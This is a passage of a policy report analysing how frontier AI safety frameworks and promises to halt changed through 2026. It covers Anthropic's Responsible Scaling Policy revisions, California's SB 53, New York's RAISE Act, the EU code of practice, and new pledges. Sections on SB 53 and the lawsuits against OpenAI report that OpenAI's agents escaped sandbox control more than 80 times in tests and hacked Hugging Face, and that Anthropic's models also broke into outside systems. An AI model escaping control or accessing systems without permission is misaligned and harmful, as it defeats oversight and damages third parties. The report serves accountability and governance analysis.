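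Anthropic's best defence is that the policy was always open to revision and had contained an exception for competitors since 2024. Mowshowitz also credits the company with announcing the change before it needed to break the old rule. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

That denial is hard to accept. Reserving the right to amend a policy doesn't warn people that the company will drop its central promise when competition gets tough, which is when a promise to pause would matter. Habryka's view seems the most reasonable, which is that the old policy was unworkable for a company that intended to stay at the frontier, so abandoning it could be right, but Anthropic should still answer for having made the promise. Williams and Freund's comparison shows why Anthropic might choose the new policy today, but it doesn't excuse the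 impression the company gave in 2023.

Chris Painter of METR raised a more practical concern. Without a threshold that halts development, danger could increase gradually, with no single moment when everyone has to pay attention. Painter did like the new emphasis on public reports and goals.

### Versions 3.1 to 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026. The log in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) describes each change, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December.

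| Version | What changed | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | A clearer threshold for automated AI research; a statement that Anthropic may pause in cases not covered by Appendix A | Clearer, but no new duty |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can demand an external review and must approve the reviewers | Stronger |
| 3.3 (26 May) | The threshold for new biological weapons moved from "significantly help" to replacing scarce experts | More specific, probably harder to reach |
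| 3.4 (8 July) | A narrower threshold for automated AI research | Probably weaker |
| 3.4 | At least 200 employees see the full Risk Report, instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weaker |
| 3.4 | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Stronger |
| 3.4 | Reports may describe the situation up to 30 days before publication | Unclear |

The Trust's new powers are the most useful of these changes. Under version 3.0, Anthropic chose its own reviewers after consulting the Trust, and a review was mandatory only in rare cases. Now the Trust, which is outside the company's management, can ask for a review at any time, though the review may be private.

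Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research requires progress to be twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained rate it had seen without such help. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for much of the increase. Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled when a single year brings roughly an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one.

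Under version 3.4, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed if AI tools made progress twice as fast as it would otherwise have been, but other sources of progress slowed down and the overall rate stayed the same. Anthropic excludes this case because it wants to detect the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration. That reason is coherent, but the exclusion means that AI could be doing a very large share of the research before the threshold applied.

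### The first threshold under the new policy

The new definition soon mattered in assessing Anthropic's models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR reviewed the private version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models in use on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

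On 10 November, Anthropic disclosed in an amended prospectus for its share offering that it had met the threshold. Zinner quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on its current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

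Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have needed security strong enough to stop theft by states before training or deploying a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress. Without it, Anthropic would have had to halt or use its exception. Under version 3.4, reaching the threshold calls for research, monitoring, tests and reports, but doesn't by itself require a halt.

It is unclear whether the duties in Appendix A apply. They depend on a highly capable model, but Anthropic's finding concerned the pace of research across the company, and it said that its newest released model probably didn't qualify. The phrase "will imminently develop" could cover its next model. If so, Anthropic would have to decide whether it was clearly ahead, or whether all its competitors were careful, before it knew whether it had to wait.

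METR's involvement shows the value and limits of external review. Its staff publicly disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company might have crossed its own threshold, which no outsider could have done from the public report alone. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. That may be true, but readers cannot check much of METR's conclusion for themselves.

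### Does the new policy meet paragraph IV?

The preamble to the Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain the change and their reasons. Anthropic clearly met this condition, explaining both at length. Meeting it does not establish whether the policy still satisfies paragraph IV.

On **the favourable reading**, the signatories left themselves free to define thresholds by estimates of risk and to take the wider setting into account. Anthropic could therefore treat a risk as intolerable only if its own model adds substantially to the risk that already exists. Its Risk Reports assess the risk that remains after mitigations, named executives decide whether to proceed, and the board and the Trust must approve if competitors' conduct plays a major part in the decision. These processes are explicit and more detailed than those of most signatories. Nothing in the policy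 forces Anthropic to release a dangerous model, and its Seoul promise still applies to anything the policy does not cover.

**The unfavourable reading** relies on the words "only if" in paragraph IV, under which a company may continue only if it assesses that residual risks would stay below its thresholds, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic now has a procedure for continuing when it believes the industry's risk is high, and it expects some of its own models may pose significant absolute risk. In the earlier worked case, Alder broke paragraph IV by releasing a model at 24 points because a competitor sold one just as dangerous. Under a policy like Anthropic's, Alder could release the same model with board approval and a candid report.

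The unfavourable reading seems better, because Anthropic has no stated level of risk at which it will always stop. It published its reasons for removing such a level but didn't set a new one. It could have set a threshold for added risk, explained it in advance and promised to stop there, which would arguably have satisfied the text. Instead it promises a strong safety argument only in certain competitive situations, and elsewhere it weighs risks against benefits.

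This fault in the framework does not prove that Anthropic has deployed a model in breach of paragraph IV. Proving that would require evidence that a particular model's residual risk was intolerable by a standard Anthropic had set, and the company has made such a breach harder to show by removing the standard. Version 2.2 had a milder form of the same fault, because its competitor clause could also have let the company proceed above a threshold.

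### Telling learning from weakening

Companies need to revise their frameworks as they learn more, so a revision isn't suspicious in itself. A change log helps outsiders judge a revision by recording what the old rule was, when the company replaced it and why. Without one, a reader sees only the current rule and may not know that it replaced a stricter one.

Anthropic's log is informative enough for readers to use it to criticize the company. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months. It said the shorter deadline had led to rushed, lower-quality tests. That explanation is plausible, and three days is a trivial delay, but readers can also see from the log that the company missed a deadline and then doubled it.

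On 14 May 2025, Anthropic changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released the first model that needed ASL-3. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting round the filters, not from a few employees stealing the weights. That may well be right, but the argument would have been more convincing a year earlier, when the company wasn't about to be held to the standard.

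Change logs can describe revisions incompletely. Anthropic's website presented version 3.1 as two minor updates, but the log in the document itself mentions a third, about how the company uses internal feedback on Risk Reports. Version 3.0 required "separate internal reviewers" to look for weaknesses in each report, but by version 3.4 Anthropic only has to solicit internal feedback. Someone who read only the summaries would probably miss this change. Anthropic posts marked-up copies of most revisions, which makes the versions easier to compare.

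Even a perfect comparison of the frameworks' texts wouldn't show whether a company had changed its behaviour. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards when it dropped the promise to pause, and it has met some of its non-binding goals early. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months ahead of schedule, although Anthropic judged the result itself.

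The clearest case is the six-week training delay that Amodei announced in November. In April, Mowshowitz had promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at a significant sacrifice. It is unclear whether six weeks is long enough to count.

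## Which promises became law, and which were pledged again

California and New York both require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework, and California can fine a company that doesn't follow its own. Neither state requires a company to halt when a model's risks become unacceptable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains a promise to halt, much like the one in paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments, but signing the code is voluntary.

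Lawmakers have mostly taken up the Seoul promise on safety frameworks, which was the easiest to check. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on making companies publish and implement these frameworks, even though the US federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. By October 2026, California, New York and Illinois had enacted such laws, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

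| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | European Union: code of practice under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties under the Act since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
| Whom it binds | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Developers of similar size | Companies that sign; the Act itself binds the rest |
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Give it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where managing the risk requires it |
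| Set thresholds | Describe them | Describe them | Set measurable ones |
| Halt | Only if the company's framework promises it | Only if the company's framework promises it | Yes, if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Outside scrutiny | Describe any use of outside assessors | Describe any use of outside assessors | Outside evaluation, with exceptions |
| Who enforces | Attorney General | Attorney General | European Commission |
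| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) says the act aims, among other things, to make how companies define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk more transparent. The act took effect on 1 January 2026 (National Law Review, *California Enacts SB 53*, 2025).

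SB 53's main duties fall on "large frontier developers". According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, these are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using a very large amount of computing power and that earn more than $500 million a year. That probably leaves out some of the smaller Seoul signatories, such as Magic and Inflection. The bill requires a large developer to write, implement and "clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework, according to its digest, reproduced by CalMatters.

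In the framework, the company must describe its thresholds, mitigations, security for unreleased weights and use of outside assessors. It must also describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, which the Seoul signatories had left open. The law defines catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

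SB 53 goes beyond the Seoul commitments mainly by attaching a penalty to the promise in paragraph VI that companies would follow their own frameworks. According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, failure to comply with the framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties, according to PolicyRisk, a site that summarises legislation. The law also bars large developers from misstating their compliance, but it excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith.

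Suppose Alder, the invented company with a threshold of 20 percentage points, is large enough for the law to apply. If its safeguards leave a margin of 24 points and it releases the model anyway, the state can fine it for breaking its own framework. But if Alder first raises the threshold to 30 points, it has probably done nothing illegal. According to PolicyRisk's summary, the law requires only that a company publish a material change, with a short reason, within 30 days. It was doubtful whether the Seoul text allowed the same move.

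California's legislators had already tried a stricter approach in 2024, when they passed SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) notes that SB 1047 included prohibitions on deployment, mandatory audits and a dedicated regulatory board, none of which are in SB 53. Legislators also weakened SB 53 before passing it. According to a later analysis by the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed companies' assessments of the risks from using their models internally from the public disclosures. Companies instead send summaries of these assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must keep them confidential.

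The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that the state has no systematic way to find out whether a company has complied. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), ARI predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It also quoted Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

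*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, is more sympathetic and describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks before governments decide on stricter rules. Companies design their own practices, because they have most of the expertise, and public bodies check what they claim. This is a reasonable way to begin, and the American Enterprise Institute likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes so quickly. But the public checks are less developed than the company practices, and the paper itself calls for California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

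The Hugging Face break-in exposed another gap, because SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The late amendments had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that cause harm, and for a loss of control the law counts only death or bodily injury. A large cyberattack that injures nobody can therefore fall outside it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but a month after the incident it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

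### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislators also passed a bill, the RAISE Act, that would have prohibited large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. The amendments removed the prohibition and brought the rest of the act close to California's SB 53.

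New York's amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's law in some respects. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with the 15 days California normally allows, and a repeat violation can cost them $3 million. The act also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers.

Legislators in both states therefore voted for something like the Seoul promise to halt, but the governors' objections kept it out of the final laws.

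### The European code

The European Union's AI Act requires companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk" to assess and mitigate that risk. The code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives them a way to show they comply. A company that refuses to sign the code must satisfy the Commission, the EU's executive, in some other way.

In the code's Safety and Security Chapter, signatories agree to go on developing, selling or using a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, the company must first take measures to make them acceptable, such as withholding the model or withdrawing it from the market. This is the closest successor to paragraph IV, and it improves on it by covering use as well as development and deployment.

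The code also handles thresholds better. A signatory must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do and explain why they are appropriate. A threshold of "significant uplift" with no test attached would be hard to defend under that rule. Alder could still raise its threshold from 20 to 30 points, but it would have to send the revised framework and its justification to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

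The company still decides what counts as acceptable, as it did under the Seoul text, but an official can now ask to see its reasoning. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine companies under the AI Act and, in serious cases, order them to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, while California can seek at most $1 million for a single violation. The Commission doesn't seem to have imposed such a fine yet, though four months is a short time for an investigation.

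Three companies without firm frameworks signed the Safety and Security Chapter. They were xAI, which wrote that it "may" shut down a dangerous system, Google, whose framework only implies a halt, and Mistral, which had published no framework. Meta, whose framework has one of the firmest halt clauses, refused to sign.

Anthropic signed too, and it remained a signatory after dropping its unilateral promise to pause in its own policy in February 2026. It has therefore agreed, for models it sells in Europe, to a version of the rule it removed from that policy. The policy and the European rule are compatible if Anthropic judges whether a risk is acceptable partly by what competitors' models already make possible, but the AI Office might not accept that.

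### Vague frameworks and legal force

SB 53 penalises companies for not following their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. If Meta continued developing a model that met its Critical threshold, California could fine it for breaking a clear promise. xAI could defend leaving a dangerous system running by pointing to the word "may" in its framework.

Companies can also keep their firmest promises out of the legal document. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. Presumably, the state's penalties for breaching a framework under SB 53 apply only to the first document. If so, those penalties did not cover Anthropic's promise to pause even before the company dropped it.

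A legal duty makes even modestly worded promises enforceable. Google DeepMind wrote that external deployment takes place "only after" its governance function has approved the safety case. Before 2026, a release without that approval would have embarrassed the company, but it could now violate California's SB 53 if Google relies on the same text there. The law also requires companies to describe capability thresholds. NVIDIA's framework had none, so the company will have to add some if it trains a model large enough for SB 53 to apply.

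Companies still seem to have an incentive to be vague, particularly in halt clauses, because halting a leading model would cost far more than $1 million. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that frameworks became fuller but their commitments to pause weakened as the legal deadlines approached. Concern about enforcement would explain this pattern, but so could competition, and Anthropic gave competitive reasons for its change.

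California's officials will partly decide how much vagueness the state tolerates. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes as it begins to implement the law. If officials require a company to describe a threshold precisely enough for someone to test it, vague wording could itself become a violation.

An early dispute showed how ambiguous wording in a safety framework can help a company defend itself. In February 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that the company treated as High capability for cybersecurity. The watchdog argued that OpenAI had skipped safeguards against misalignment that its framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording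 was ambiguous. More precise wording would have settled the question. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company was "confident in our compliance" with the law.

The Midas Project's second accusation, in September 2026, may be easier to judge, because anyone can check whether a company has published a document. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's claim that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so for its Astra models. Both accusations came from a campaigning group using public information, much as ARI had predicted, and neither appears to have led to a penalty under SB 53.

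### California's suit against OpenAI

When the California Attorney General's Office sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, it relied on older and broader laws than SB 53. The caption of its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that are unlawful under other statutes, so SB 53 could still enter the case that way.

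The Attorney General, Rob Bonta, argues that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment with known weaknesses. He claims this was a nuisance because it endangered the public at large. According to the complaint, OpenAI also misled the public by giving assurances that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, while it "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

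If a court accepts that second argument, a company could face penalties for a misleading safety promise even if no statute required the promise. The same reasoning might apply to a signatory that advertised its Seoul commitments and ignored them. However, it would work best against specific promises, which gives companies another reason to be vague.

California is asking for court orders requiring OpenAI to change its practices, the return of any improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The suit names two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted 80 loss-of-control incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total only $400,000 (80 × 2 × $2,500). Courts can also count violations by the number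 of people misled, which could make the total much larger. An order limiting how OpenAI tests models would probably matter more to the company than either penalty.

According to Xinhua's account of the complaint, OpenAI told investigators that its agents had escaped its control more than 80 times during tests, but the company had made only 27 of these cases public. Bonta's office served its subpoena on 30 September and sued less than seven weeks later. It still accuses the company of stonewalling. The complaint, as quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), describes OpenAI's response as "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages.

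OpenAI disputes how these allegations portray it. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. The objection has some basis, since Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests, but it doesn't answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

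### The private suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September. The suit, brought under the Unfair Competition Law, alleges that OpenAI broke California's anti-hacking law, the Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act. LASST wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering computer systems without permission and does not seek damages, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

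LASST also relies on AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026. It bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Some press coverage wrongly attributed this rule to another law, SB 53.

AB 316 removes one defence, but LASST must still prove its case. The anti-hacking law applies to someone who "knowingly" gains or causes access without permission, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). OpenAI maintains that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. LASST may therefore have to show that ignoring earlier warnings amounts to knowledge. It must also show that it has a right to sue, since Hugging Face isn't a party. LASST argues that it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack, which seems a fairly indirect injury.

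Neither lawsuit requires a court to decide whether OpenAI crossed a threshold or should have halted under paragraph IV. Ordinary law on deception, nuisance and hacking covered conduct that the frameworks and SB 53 did not, because the break-in was far below the level of harm that OpenAI's thresholds address.

### The pledges of 2026

Companies signed at least three more sets of voluntary promises in 2026. As governments and the press have described them, none repeats the Seoul promises to set thresholds or to halt.

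The first came from the AI summit in New Delhi in February, which followed the Paris summit. Under the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, developers agreed to share anonymised statistics on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. These aims are useful, particularly for countries where developers test their models least, but they have little to do with severe risks.

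The White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, from late September, is much closer to the Seoul commitments. Its six corporate signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI) had all joined the Seoul commitments by February 2025. Two other leading developers from the Seoul list, Microsoft and Amazon, were not among them. The pledge has four points:

- The companies will use internal controls to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development* lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats among the areas covered, along with preventing models from hacking other systems.
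- An internal team will have the power to make sure that these controls work.
- Independent outsiders will assess the companies.
- An independent committee of the board will review reports on the controls.

This pledge is firmer on outside scrutiny than paragraph VIII of the Seoul commitments, which a company could satisfy by disclosing that it involved no outsiders. The first point also covers models during training, so it addresses the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face incident. But a company could carry out all four points, learn from its auditors that a model was dangerous, and release it without breaking the pledge.

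Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the government announced no way to enforce the commitment. President Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, described it as a start.

The White House has since followed up with dates for specific steps, which the hosts of the Seoul and Paris summits didn't do. According to LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, companies have until 31 December 2026 to set up their internal safety teams and arrange outside evaluations, and until 31 January 2027 to establish the controls and review committees. It is unknown what would happen to a company that missed these deadlines. Still, a short list of separate steps with deadlines should make it easier to see who has done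 what than it was after Paris.

The Dumfries House Principles, which companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA signed in early December 2026, are the most general of the three. They grew out of a meeting King Charles hosted in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that holds conferences on international affairs, drafted them. The ten principles cover human control, fairness, dignity and the environment, and include a promise to build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". LaCasse found it unclear whether they bind anyone. The Seoul signatories had at least agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold, but no comparable test exists for "safe by design".
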